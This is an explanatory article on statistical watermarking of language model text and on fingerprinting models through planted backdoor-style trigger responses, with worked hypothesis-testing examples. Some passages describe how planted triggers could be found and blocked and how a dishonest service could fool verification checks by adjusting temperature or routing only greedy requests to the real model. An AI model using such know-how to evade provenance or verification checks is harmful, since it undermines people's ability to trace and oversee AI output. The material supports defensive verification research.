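# Statistical watermarks for language model text: how detection works, and why verification that expects one correct answer fails

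## How a language model chooses words and what a watermark test asks

A statistical watermark is a pattern in a language model's word choices. Readers do not notice it, but anyone with a secret value called the key can test a passage for it. The mark is entirely in the wording, so it needs no hidden characters and survives copying and pasting. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) reported that Google was already watermarking the output of its Gemini chatbot. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), future Claude models will also watermark their text, because the EU now requires providers to mark AI-generated content.

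Engineers also use "watermark" for an older practice, in which the owner of a model trains it to give unusual answers to secret questions and later identifies a stolen copy by asking it the same questions. That check compares each answer with the one the owner expects, so it works best where only one answer can count as right. A watermark in text instead needs places where the model could acceptably have written several different things. The number of acceptable continuations therefore matters to both methods, and it depends on how a model chooses each word.

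### From a prompt to the next word

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI estimates that 100 tokens are about 75 English words, and notes that "red", "Red" and "red" with a space before it can be different tokens. Software turns each token into a number before the model processes it. *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* (Raschka, 2026) shows "The capital of Germany is" as the five numbers 785, 6722, 315, 9856 and 374.

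The model uses such a list to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of entries. A formula called the softmax then converts the logits into the next-token distribution, a set of probabilities that add up to one.

Two examples from Anthropic's explanation show how much these distributions can differ. After "The weather today was cold and", a model could plausibly continue with "overcast" or "grey", and either would serve the reader equally well, but "sugary" has almost no chance of being chosen. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only suitable next word is "Mathematica".

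The program must then pick one token. It can always take the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding, but chatbots usually draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. The draw is like laying the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and picking a random point on it. If "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of one half, a random number below 0.5 gives "overcast" and a higher one gives "grey". In the Newton sentence, "Mathematica" covers nearly the whole line, so almost any random number lands on it. The program appends the chosen token to the text, and the model computes a new distribution. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

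The operator can sharpen or flatten the distribution before the draw with a setting called temperature. If zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, the softmax gives

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to about 99% and 1%, while raising it to 2 changes them to 75% and 25%. Operators may also discard unlikely tokens, for instance by keeping only the *k* most probable. The Google watermark acts on the distribution that remains after these adjustments, so the operator's settings help determine how much the watermark can influence which token is chosen.

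### Entropy

That room has a standard measure, the entropy of the next-token distribution:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The unit is the bit, and one bit is the freedom in one toss of a fair coin. When only one token is possible the entropy is zero. For a choice between two tokens it falls quickly as one of them comes to dominate:

| Probabilities | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 | 1 bit |
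| 90% / 10% | 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 | 0.47 bits |
| 99% / 1% | 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.644 | 0.08 bits |

In the last row, the model could still write either token, but a hundred consecutive choices like this contain only about 8 bits in total, the same as eight coin tosses. The number of possible tokens is therefore a poor measure of how much freedom a passage contains.

Entropy varies widely from token to token in real text. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured it at more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, generated while working through competition mathematics problems at a temperature of 1. Entropy was below 0.01 at about half of the tokens and above 0.672 at only a fifth. If the paper uses natural logarithms, 0.672 is about 0.97 bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit, so the model had less freedom than a coin toss at roughly four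 tokens in five. Entropy tended to be highest at connecting words such as "however" and "since", while word endings, fragments of code and pieces of formulas were close to forced. Step-by-step mathematics is probably a hard case for watermarking, and ordinary prose should leave the model more choice.

The strength of a watermark depends on both the kind of text and the model. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) note in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that computer code typically has lower entropy than stories, so the same watermarking method marks it more weakly. Dathathri and colleagues add that larger or more advanced models tend to have less uncertainty about the next token, and that training on human ratings can reduce it further. If that trend holds, text from better models may be harder to watermark on the same prompt.

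### The key and the pseudorandom function

In ordinary sampling, nobody keeps the random numbers used to choose tokens or can work them out from the text. A watermark makes the choice of tokens depend on numbers that the key holder can recompute.

The tool for this is a pseudorandom function, which takes the key and some input and returns numbers that look random but are completely determined by the two. In most text watermarks, the input is the seeding window, the few tokens just before the one the model is about to produce. Dathathri and colleagues used a window of four tokens. If each word in the weather sentence is one token, the window before the open choice is "today was cold and". The same key and window give the same numbers every time, in any document. Changing "cold" to "wet", or using another key, gives numbers with no visible relation to the earlier ones.

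Cryptographers define "looks random" exactly. *Watermarking for Generative Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Mantri and Wang, 2026) gives one version, in which a tester without the key can query one function, either the keyed one or a truly random one, and has to work out which it is. The keyed function is pseudorandom if no efficient procedure does better than chance by more than a tiny margin, set here at 2^−λ, where λ is a security parameter. The key must be at least λ bits long, since otherwise an attacker could guess it.

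Anthropic compares the arrangement to a game of Monopoly in which the players read their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The game plays the same, but someone with a list of the moves could later check them against pi. The comparison leaves out secrecy, since anyone can look up pi but only the holder of the key can check for a watermark.

A detector with the key can run that check without the prompt or the model. The seeding windows are in the passage itself, so the detector can recompute the numbers at each position and measure how well the tokens agree with them.

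### A coin that may be bent

Some agreement will always occur by chance, so the detector has to distinguish chance from a pattern. Testing whether a coin lands heads too often poses the same problem.

The test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the coin is fair. Suppose 100 tosses give 60 heads. A fair coin would give 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so the result is two standard deviations above the mean, which is a z-score of 2. The p-value is the probability that a fair coin would give 60 or more heads, which is 0.028.

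To decide whether a coin is bent, the tester sets a threshold before tossing, such as calling it bent at 63 heads or more. A fair coin reaches that threshold in 0.6% of trials, which is the false-positive rate. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time reaches it in about 31% of trials, which is the detection rate. Lowering the threshold to 51 heads would catch the bent coin 97% of the time but would also wrongly flag 46% of fair coins, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate.

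More tosses make a bias much easier to detect. With 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the share of heads is the same as before, but the z-score is 6.3, and a fair coin would produce at least that many heads only about once in seven billion trials. For a biased coin, the expected excess of heads grows in proportion to the number of tosses, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number.

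For text, suppose the keyed numbers label every token in the vocabulary heads or tails, afresh at each position. Someone writing without the key chooses words without regard to the labels, so about half are heads. A watermarked model favours tokens labelled heads wherever it has a choice. Where it has none, as with "Mathematica", it writes the same token whatever its label, so that position adds no evidence. A watermark is therefore easier to detect in longer passages and in those with higher entropy.

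The null hypothesis is now that the writer did not use the key. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* why this hypothesis is so convenient. It covers every human author and every unmarked model, and nobody can write down how all of them choose their words. The test doesn't require such a description, because if the labels behave like random ones that are independent of the text, any source without the key lands on heads at a known rate, whatever its style.

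Services such as Pangram have no key and instead guess at AI authorship from habits of phrasing. Their developers measure false positives on a collection of sample texts, and the figure may not hold for other kinds of writing. Dathathri and colleagues note that such classifiers may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often. Wang (2025) stresses in *Watermarking GenAI (Part 2)* that the watermark test's false positive rate does not depend on such a collection, because it is a probability over the random choice of key and applies to any fixed text.

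A small p-value is still easy to misread. The American Statistical Association's position is that a p-value does not measure the probability that the hypothesis is true (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*). Suppose a mint tests 10,000 coins, 10 of them bent, with a false-positive rate of 1%. About 100 fair coins will fail, so a coin that fails is much more likely to be fair than bent, even if the test catches every bent one. A high p-value does not show that a human wrote the passage, because text from a model with a different key, or with no watermark, would give the same result.

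### Marking a text and marking a model

Here, a verifier (for example, an editor with a manuscript) has a passage and a key. They did not choose the prompt and cannot ask for a second sample.

The owner of a model often has another worry, that somebody else is running a copy of it. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large language model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and the head of the French company Mistral later confirmed that it was one of his firm's internal models. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, give this as an example of why developers want to mark the model itself. An owner trying to establish whether a system is a copy need not be interested in any single passage of its output.

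A model's owner might look for a mark in a suspect model's parameters if they had access to them. *EmbTracker* (2026) describes assuming such access as often unrealistic, since outsiders can usually only send a model inputs and read its outputs. Owners therefore train their model to respond in a chosen way to secret inputs (a trigger set), and later send those inputs to the suspect model.

The terms overlap. Xu and colleagues classify many of these methods as "model fingerprinting", and they count some methods that alter a model's parameters as text watermarking, because the purpose is to trace what the model writes. Grouping the methods by what the verifier has access to is more useful. A verifier who has only a passage must test its existing words for a statistical bias. One who can query the model chooses the questions, but must decide beforehand which answers will count as a match.

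## Why checking against one correct answer fails for generated text

Much of the early work on querying suspect models dealt with image classifiers. A classifier returns one label from a fixed list, so it is easy to check whether its answer matches the label the owner expected. A language model can answer a question correctly in many ways, which makes the same procedure fail at several points. Most of the fixes work only for someone who can still query the model.

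### Trigger sets

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, used a known security flaw to watermark neural networks. A network has so many parameters that it can memorise strange responses to a few chosen inputs without getting worse at its ordinary work. Attackers can use this to plant a hidden behaviour, known as a backdoor. In their method, the owner plants a backdoor to mark the model as theirs.

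The owner starts by collecting inputs that nobody else is likely to try. Adi and colleagues took 100 abstract images and assigned each a random label. One, for example, was labeled "automobile". The images and their labels form the trigger set. The labels have to be wrong or arbitrary because any good classifier will label a photograph of a cat correctly, so a match on that photograph would not distinguish the owner's model from others. They then trained the network on ordinary pictures, adding two trigger images to each batch so that it learned both.

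The owner also publishes a commitment to the trigger set, ideally somewhere that records the date. The commitment keeps the set secret while preventing the owner from changing it later. Without it, anyone could show a model 100 unusual pictures, write down its answers and present the list as their own trigger set.

To test a suspect model, the owner opens the commitment, submits the trigger images and counts how many of the returned labels match the committed ones. Under Adi and colleagues' rule, the mark is present if all but a small fraction match. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in 10 classes, their marked networks returned the committed label for all 100 trigger images, and an unmarked network did so for 7. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the marked networks matched on all 100 and an unmarked network on 1. Marking changed accuracy on ordinary test images by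 less than half a percentage point.

The unmarked networks scored above zero because some matches happen by chance. *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives a formal decision rule that corrects for these matches. With |T| triggers and |L| labels, an unrelated model should match about |T|/|L| of the triggers.

Suppose there are 10 labels and 100 triggers, and a suspect matches 30. The null hypothesis is that the suspect has nothing to do with the owner's model, so each trigger matches with probability 1/10. The expected number of matches is 10, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. The p-value is the binomial probability of 30 or more:

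P(X ≥ 30) = Σₖ C(100, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 30 to 100,

which is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 40 million. A thief could retrain the copy until 70 of the 100 planted answers had gone, and the other 30 would still be strong evidence. Adi and colleagues' rule would not accept 30 matches, but it is far stricter than it needs to be if the only worry is an accident.

Adi and colleagues get the figure of 1/10 by assuming that a classifier labels meaningless pictures at random, which real classifiers may not do. The figure holds for any unrelated model anyway, because the owner drew the planted labels at random from 10 options. Even if a model called nearly every abstract image a bird, each planted label would have a one in ten chance of matching the model's answer. A watermark test on text similarly gets its false-positive rate from the random choice of the key.

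### What the count takes for granted

This kind of test, exact-match verification, relies on three assumptions:

- A match is well defined. Two labels are the same or they are not.
- The chance of an accidental match is known. It is one divided by the number of labels.
- The model answers the same way each time. Adi and colleagues define classification as a deterministic procedure, so the same picture always gets the same label.

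All three fail when the model writes text, and the failure of repetition is the easiest to put a number on.

Suppose the owner of a language model asks it a secret question, records the 100-token answer, and later puts the same question to a model they suspect is a copy. If the model chooses each token from two equally likely options, which is one bit of entropy per token, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible answers, or about 10³⁰. The chance that the same model gives the recorded answer again is therefore 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Even if the suspected model is a stolen copy, the owner will almost certainly see no match and wrongly conclude that it is someone else's model.

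One bit per token is on the high side for some current models. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) measured how improbable the chosen tokens were when three open models answered ordinary chat prompts, and found averages of roughly 0.4 to 0.7 bits per token (0.27 to 0.51 nats). At the lowest of these rates, a typical 100-token answer has a probability of about one in 500 billion, and the model would repeat a typical ten-token answer only about 7% of the time.

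Greedy decoding does not solve the problem, because many services do not let outsiders choose it and it does not guarantee identical text anyway. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 greedy runs of one large Qwen model on the same input produced 80 different outputs. The outputs differed because a computer rounds after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ in its last digits from a + (b + c), and a busy server may change the order of its additions with the number of requests it is handling. When two tokens are almost tied, this small difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text then follows from a different token. Thinking Machines Lab also showed that special software can remove much of this variation on fixed hardware, but a model's owner cannot expect a thief to install it. A thief who has trained the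 copy further will have changed its outputs much more than rounding does.

### Matching by meaning

The owner could instead accept any answer that means the same as the expected one. The true copy would then match far more often, but so would unrelated models.

If someone asks two unrelated models why the sky is blue, both will explain that air scatters blue light more than red. If one also names Rayleigh scattering and the other mentions sunsets, two careful judges could disagree about whether the answers are the same. The number of matches would then depend on the judge.

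Suppose the owner chooses a judge and has 100 such questions, and a competent model with no connection to the owner's gives equivalent answers to 40 of them. If the owner carries over the one-in-ten rate from the classifier, 40 matches is ten standard deviations above the mean, and the test falsely implicates the unrelated model with a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the owner uses the correct rate for this model, which is 40%, then 40 matches is the expected number, and the p-value is 0.54.

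The 40 is an invented number, and the difficulty is that nobody can derive the true one. A classifier's chance rate comes from its list of labels, but generated text has no such list. The rate depends on the questions, the judge and the suspect model. It probably rises with the suspect's quality, because good models tend to agree on correct answers. If so, an honest competitor with an excellent model runs the greatest risk of a false accusation.

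Unlike a model's owner, an editor with a manuscript does not know what prompt, if any, produced the text, so the editor has no expected answer to compare it with. Even guessing the prompt correctly would not help much, because the same model would write something different the second time.

### Training in one improbable answer

A question can have many good answers, so a model's owner can train the model to give one fixed, unrelated answer to secret prompts. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did this with ten prompts. Each was a scrambled string of characters drawn from classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". The planted response to all ten was the Japanese word for hedgehog. The training set had at most 60 examples, most of them ordinary instructions that kept the model behaving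 normally, and training a 13-billion-parameter model took less than a minute.

This makes verification work much as it did for the classifier. The answer is a single word, so the owner can check for an exact match. The marked model gives that word nearly every time, because training has put almost all the probability on it. An unrelated model is very unlikely to reply to gibberish with "hedgehog", although nobody can calculate that chance exactly, unlike the classifier's one in ten.

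The main experiments tested whether the fingerprint survives when someone else trains the model further. The researchers marked 11 models and made 51 adapted versions of them. One variant of the method recovered the planted response to all ten prompts every time, but it requires access to the suspect model's parameters. The basic query-only variant recovered 32% to 78% of the responses, depending on the model. The team improved it by wrapping the scrambled text in a chat-style request and training the model only on the response. The improved version recovered every response in 11 of 12 adapted models and 75% in the other. To test the case where the owner cannot count on greedy decoding, the team set the temperature to 0.7, and average recall over ten rounds was still at least 87.5%.

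With this method, inputs that merely resemble the secret prompts can also trigger the planted word. This happened for 35.7% of such inputs in one adapted model and 19.6% in another, but for none in eight of the twelve models. A thief who experiments with scrambled text might therefore find the fingerprint and block it. The ten secret prompts also share one answer, so ten matches are weaker evidence than they would be with ten independently drawn labels. A model that happened to answer gibberish with "hedgehog" would probably match on most of them.

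This repair doesn't help the editor. When the researchers had four marked models freely write 2,000 sentences each, the planted word appeared in only one sentence. This keeps the fingerprint secret, but an essay from such a model will almost certainly show no sign of it.

### Measuring how often innocent models match

Another option is to keep comparing meanings but measure the accidental match rate instead of assuming it. *VertMark* (Cheng, Kong and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that specialise in medicine, finance or law. It rejects exact string matching for generated text as "not feasible", since even similar inputs rarely produce identical outputs.

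The mark is a set of secret synonyms. A language model represents each token by a vector, which is a list of numbers. The owner picks eight rare tokens and overwrites the vector of each with a slightly altered copy of the vector of a common professional term. The model then treats each rare token roughly like the common term. This requires no training and takes about ten seconds.

To test a suspect model, the owner writes ten sentences containing each common term and makes a second version of each sentence with the rare token replacing the term. The owner submits both versions to the model. A marked model should respond to both in much the same way, while the rare token should make other models' responses differ more. A separate program converts each output into a vector that represents its meaning and measures the similarity between the two vectors. The pair counts as a match if the similarity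 exceeds a threshold.

The owner sets the threshold by testing a marked and an unmarked version of the model and choosing the value at which the marked model's share of matching pairs exceeds the unmarked model's by the most. Across six text-generation tasks, between 85% and 93% of pairs matched on marked models and between 3% and 22% on unmarked ones. With 80 pairs, that is at least 68 matches against at most about 17, and chance alone would hardly ever close that gap. The mark also survived some rewording. When another model paraphrased the outputs, the match rate fell from 85% to 83% on one medical task and from 91% to 63% on a financial task.

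These rates are for pairs of outputs. They do not give the chance of accusing an innocent model, and the unmarked rate comes from the owner's own model before marking. A competitor's model might ignore words it does not recognise. It would then give nearly the same output for both versions of a sentence and could match far more than 22% of the time. For classification tasks, Cheng and colleagues guard against this with a control word. If the rare token is "Lodging", for example, they also try "Residence" and check whether the model reacts differently. Their test for generated text has no such control. They also seem to have set the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the rates. If so, the rates would look somewhat worse on new sentences.

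### Comparing a model with itself

The control word suggests a better way to handle the unknown rate, which is to use the suspect model as its own reference. *CodeMark* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses this method to test whether someone trained a code-writing model on a dataset without permission.

Programmers can often write the same instruction in two ways. In Python, `[]` and `list()` both create an empty list, and `range(10)` and `range(0, 10)` produce the same numbers. Sun and colleagues searched 412,178 Python functions for places where a new list came a line or more before a range, and rewrote both instructions in the less usual form. The programs still did exactly the same thing, but the changes, made in 4,083 places, created an artificial pattern in which `list()` tends to come before `range(0, …)`. A model trained on the data learns this pattern.

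The test uses up to 1,000 of the altered functions, each cut off just before the `range` call. The suspect model completes each function once with `list()` in the opening lines and once with `[]`. If it writes `range(0, …)` more often after `list()`, it was probably trained on the marked data.

The test compares how often a model writes `range(0, …)` after each of the two openings, so no single completion is right or wrong. A model that wasn't trained on marked data may use the pattern often or never, but the rate should be the same after both openings. The null hypothesis is that the form of the list makes no difference, and a t-test measures how far the two counts depart from it. The paper swaps the labels of its two hypotheses, but the calculation is standard. Sun and colleagues tested four such pairs of patterns, two in Python and two in Java, on two small models. The p-value was at most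 0.0021 for models trained on marked data and at least 0.71 for unmarked models.

All eight p-values for the unmarked text are above 0.7. When the null hypothesis is true, an accurate p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so eight independent tests would give this result only about once in 15,000 times. The test is probably conservative, at least with these patterns, and its p-values should not be read as exact false-positive rates.

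This comparison works only if the owner planted the habit before the model was trained, and finding it takes up to 2,000 completions. The two patterns must also be unrelated in ordinary code. If programmers who write `list()` also tend to write `range(0, …)`, a model could learn the connection from anyone's data. The prompts come from the marked dataset, parts of which a model may have memorised, so the effect could be weaker on new code. The models had only 60 million and 124 million parameters, so the size of the effect in a much larger model is unknown.

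### Comparing whole distributions

Unlike an owner looking for a stolen model, a customer who pays for access wants to know whether a service that advertises a certain open model really runs it or has swapped in a cheaper version. The customer can download the advertised model, collect many answers from it and from the service, and test whether the two collections could have come from the same source.

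Gao, Liang and Guestrin call this *Model Equality Testing* in their 2025 paper of that name. As Karvonen and colleagues describe it, the method scores the similarity of two answers by how many positions hold the same character or token. If x and x′ are two answers from the trusted model, y and y′ are two from the service, and k is the similarity score, the test estimates

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

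where E stands for the average over many answers and MMD for maximum mean discrepancy. If the sources are the same, an answer from one is on average as similar to an answer from the other as two answers from a single source are to each other, and the total is zero. Estimates from a limited sample will miss zero by a little. The customer can find out how much to expect by shuffling all the answers into two random groups and repeating the calculation many times.

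This kind of test doesn't require any answer to recur or anyone to specify which answers are correct, but it needs many samples. Karvonen and colleagues report that a related test by Zhu and others typically draws 100 answers from the reference model for each prompt, and that it could not reliably detect a version of a model whose parameters had been compressed to 8 bits each.

The null hypothesis is now that the two models are the same, so a small p-value is evidence of a difference. A large one may mean that the models are identical or that the customer collected too few answers. The test suits a customer who suspects a substitution, but it is much less useful to an owner who wants to prove copying. If a thief trains the stolen model a little further, its output distribution changes, and the test will correctly detect a difference.

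A dishonest service might also adjust its output to match the expected averages. Karvonen and colleagues did this against a simple check that measures only how probable the chosen tokens are on average. They ran a cheaper, 4-bit version of a Llama model and adjusted its temperature until its average matched the full model's. The check then did little better than guessing. They argue that tests on distributions can be manipulated in general, but they attacked only this average, so it is less clear how easily someone could fool *Model Equality Testing*.

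### Replaying the random numbers

Karvonen and colleagues' own solution is to give the verifier the random numbers. Many servers do not sample by picking a point on a line, as in the earlier description. They add a random number to the logit of every token and take the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the i that maximises ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the logit, T is the temperature and gᵢ is a random number from what statisticians call the Gumbel distribution. That distribution has the convenient property that each token wins exactly as often as its softmax probability requires. The program computes all the gᵢ from a starting number, the seed, so anyone who has the seed can recompute them.

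The verifier feeds the prompt and the service's answer into a trusted copy of the model, which gives the logits at every position in one pass. The verifier then adds the recomputed random numbers and looks up which token should have won. With the randomness fixed, there is almost always only one. The results for the three models show how much the seed contributes:

| Model | Average information per token | Tokens that match with the right seed | Tokens that match with a wrong seed |
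|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 bits | 99% | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.55 bits | 99% | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.39 bits | 95–100% | 85% |

A wrong seed still predicts at least three quarters of the tokens, because most tokens are so likely that almost any random numbers would select them. All the evidence about the seed comes from the remaining tokens, where several options were plausible. Agreement with a wrong seed is highest for the model with the lowest entropy.

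An exact match on the whole answer would still be a poor test. If 99% of tokens match and the mismatches are independent, a 100-token answer matches completely only about 37% of the time, so the verifier would reject nearly two in three honest answers. DiFR avoids this by checking each token given the tokens the service had already written, so one mismatch does not make later tokens mismatch too. It also penalizes each mismatch by how far the service's token scored below the verifier's top choice. A near-tie that rounding could explain adds almost nothing to the total penalty, while a large gap adds a lot.

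Averaged over 300 tokens, this score separated honest runs from a 4-bit version of the model almost perfectly. Detecting subtler changes took thousands of tokens. The verifier still has to decide which differences to accept. One widely used software package, running the same Qwen model, produced deviations about as large as those from a mild form of compression. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main set of honest runs, but someone else could reasonably have included it.

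To use this method, the verifier needs the model's parameters, the seed, the exact sampling procedure and the full prompt, which rules out customers of closed models. Greedy decoding removes the need for a seed, and Karvonen and colleagues used it to examine five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. Two of the services with higher scores were using an older template with an older system prompt, so the model received different input, which probably explained much of the difference in scores. A service could also cheat a check that uses only greedy requests by running the proper model for those and a cheaper one for all other requests.

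### Testing for the key instead of the answer

DiFR works because the verifier checks whether the choices in a given answer follow from particular random numbers. It doesn't matter whether the answer is correct or whether the model would give it again. A text watermark applies the same idea to a passage when nobody has kept its prompt or seed.

The random numbers come from the key and the seeding window, so a verifier with the key can recompute them from the passage alone. Without the prompt and the model, however, the verifier cannot work out which token the model should have chosen. It can only run a weaker test, which counts how often the passage uses tokens that the key favours at each position, such as those on a green list.

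This restores two things the classifier check had: each token is either on the list or not, and the rate of accidental matches is known, for the same reason that an unrelated classifier matches one random label in ten. The model also doesn't have to give the same answer twice. Suppose the key favours half the vocabulary, and a watermarked model answers a question twice in quite different words. One answer has 70 favoured tokens out of 100, and the other has 68. Chance would give about 50, as with the coin tosses, so each answer is good evidence of the watermark by itself.

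The watermark test does not show whether an answer is true, and two models that use the same key will leave the same kind of mark. The test also depends on the model being able to choose among several valid outputs, which is why exact matching fails. When a prompt has only one valid output, the test has nothing to measure.

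## Green-list watermarks: favouring some words and counting them

The simplest way to make a model use certain tokens more often is to raise their logits before sampling. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme that does this and a test that counts the favoured tokens. Later papers usually call the scheme KGW, after the first three authors.

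### Splitting the vocabulary

For each new token, the program goes through five steps:

1. The model computes its logits as usual.
2. A pseudorandom function combines the key with the seeding window and returns a number.
3. The program uses that number to shuffle the vocabulary. It puts a fixed share of the tokens, γ, on a green list and the others on a red list.
4. It adds a constant, δ, to the logit of every green token.
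5. It applies the softmax to the changed logits and draws a token from the resulting probabilities.

The next position has a different window and so a different green list. In the original experiments the window was a single token, so "grey" might be green after "and" but red after "looked". Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a public version without a secret key, in which anyone who knows the function in step 2 can rebuild the lists.

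Their paper starts with a harsher rule that the program never draws a red token. With γ = 0.5, someone writing without the lists has a 1/2ᵀ chance of avoiding red tokens T times in a row, or one in 65,536 for 16 tokens. The hard rule is therefore very easy to detect, but it also stops the model from writing words that the text needs. "Barack" is nearly always followed by "Obama", but with half of all possible keys, "Obama" is red after "Barack", so a model using one of those keys could never write the full name. Much computer code would have the same problem.

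Because δ is finite, the soft rule leaves every token possible. A nearly certain token has a much higher logit than the alternatives, so it is usually chosen even when it is red. As δ grows without limit, the soft rule approaches the hard one.

### What the bias does to a choice between two words

Adding δ to a token's logit multiplies its weight in the softmax by e^δ. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one green and one red, and the green one has probability p. Its new probability is

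p′ = p e^δ / (p e^δ + 1 − p).

| Green token's original probability | With δ = 1 | With δ = 2 | With δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 99% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 94% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.07% | 1.5% |

With δ = 2, the program usually picks a green word over an equally likely red one, but a green word with a very low original probability stays rare. With δ = 5, a green word that the model would otherwise pick one time in a hundred appears more often than the obvious red one.

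If both words are green, or both red, the bias multiplies their weights equally and their probabilities don't change. At γ = 0.5 this happens about half the time. For an even choice and δ = 2, the probability of a green token is therefore ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ½ × 0.88 = 0.69. A 200-token passage of such choices would contain about 138 green tokens, compared with 100 expected by chance. If one word has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, the probability of a green token is only 0.52.

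The bias also changes what the model writes on average over all possible keys, so the scheme is not distortion-free, even for a single token. Suppose the model chooses between two words with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and δ = 2. The likelier word stays at 90% when both words are the same colour, rises to 98.5% when only it is green, and falls to 55% when only it is red. Its average is 83%, so the less likely word rises from 10% to 17%.

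Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023) proved in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* that the bias can raise or lower a token's probability at any one position by a factor of at most e^δ. For δ = 2 the factor is 7.4, so this limit on distortion is loose for a reader who cares whether each word fits.

### Counting green tokens

To test a passage, the detector rebuilds the green list at each position and checks whether the next token is on it. Under the null hypothesis the writer did not use the key, so each token is green with probability γ. If a green token counts as 1 and a red one as 0, a single token has mean γ and variance

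γ(1 − γ)² + (1 − γ)γ² = γ(1 − γ).

For independent tokens, the means and the variances add up. The number of green tokens, G, in a passage of T tokens then has mean γT and variance Tγ(1 − γ). Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the z-score:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

Suppose 130 of 200 tokens are green and γ = 0.5. The expected number is 100 and the standard deviation is √50 = 7.07, so z = 30 / 7.07 = 4.24. The normal curve gives a p-value of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 90,000.

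The normal curve is an approximation here, because G follows a binomial distribution. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026) uses the exact binomial probability of G or more green tokens. For 130 green tokens out of 200, this is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 75,000, which is close to the normal approximation.

It matters much more in short passages with a small γ. Kirchenbauer and colleagues open their paper with a 36-token example in which γ = 0.25. The passage has 28 green tokens, compared with 9 expected by chance, and they report a p-value of 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. The exact binomial p-value is 4.6 × 10⁻¹¹, nearly 800 times larger. Either is overwhelming evidence, but anyone who quotes a p-value in a dispute should use the exact one.

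Both calculations assume that the tokens are independent. Repeated phrases break this assumption, since the same window always produces the same green list.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when its z-score is above 4, which gives a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. At γ = 0.5, a 200-token passage needs at least 129 green tokens to be flagged. Under the hard rule, 16 green tokens in a row are enough to reach a score of 4. The soft rule needs longer passages because some tokens will be red.

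The formula doesn't use the model's probabilities, so an editor can apply it to a manuscript without the model. The prompt would matter only for the first token or two, whose windows lie partly outside the passage, and the detector can skip those. The editor does need the key, γ, the pseudorandom function and the model's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. A different tokenizer would produce different windows and so the wrong lists.

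The formula does not contain δ either, so an operator can use a weaker bias for code than for prose, or watermark only suspicious accounts, without changing the detector. The drawback of leaving out the model is that the detector cannot identify forced words. It counts every token equally, so the forced words dilute the signal from the rest.

### What a stronger bias costs

Researchers usually measure the loss of quality by perplexity, which they compute from the probabilities that a second model assigns to the tokens in the text. A perplexity of 20 means that each token was, on average, as hard for that model to predict as a random choice among 20 equally likely tokens. A higher value means that the text was less predictable to the second model.

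The original detection results come from OPT-1.3B, a small model that Meta released in 2022. The model continued news articles for about 200 tokens, with γ = 0.5 and a threshold of 4. The detection rate was 76.7% at δ = 1, 98.4% at δ = 2 and 99.6% at δ = 5. The researchers found no false positives in the roughly 500 texts of each run, but that is too few texts to confirm a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000.

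Those figures are now mostly of historical interest. In *Flip, Don't Shuffle*, Ceppi and Sanchez (2026) ran the same scheme on Qwen3-8B with 500 prompts and used a larger Qwen model to judge the text. Unwatermarked text had a perplexity of about 5.4.

| δ | Mean z-score, γ = 0.5 | Added perplexity, γ = 0.5 | Mean z-score, γ = 0.25 | Added perplexity, γ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.19 | 0.31 | 3.21 | 0.25 |
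| 2 | 5.80 | 0.98 | 6.93 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 10.26 | 4.01 | 15.54 | 6.91 |
| 10 | 11.77 | 6.63 | 17.63 | 11.2 |

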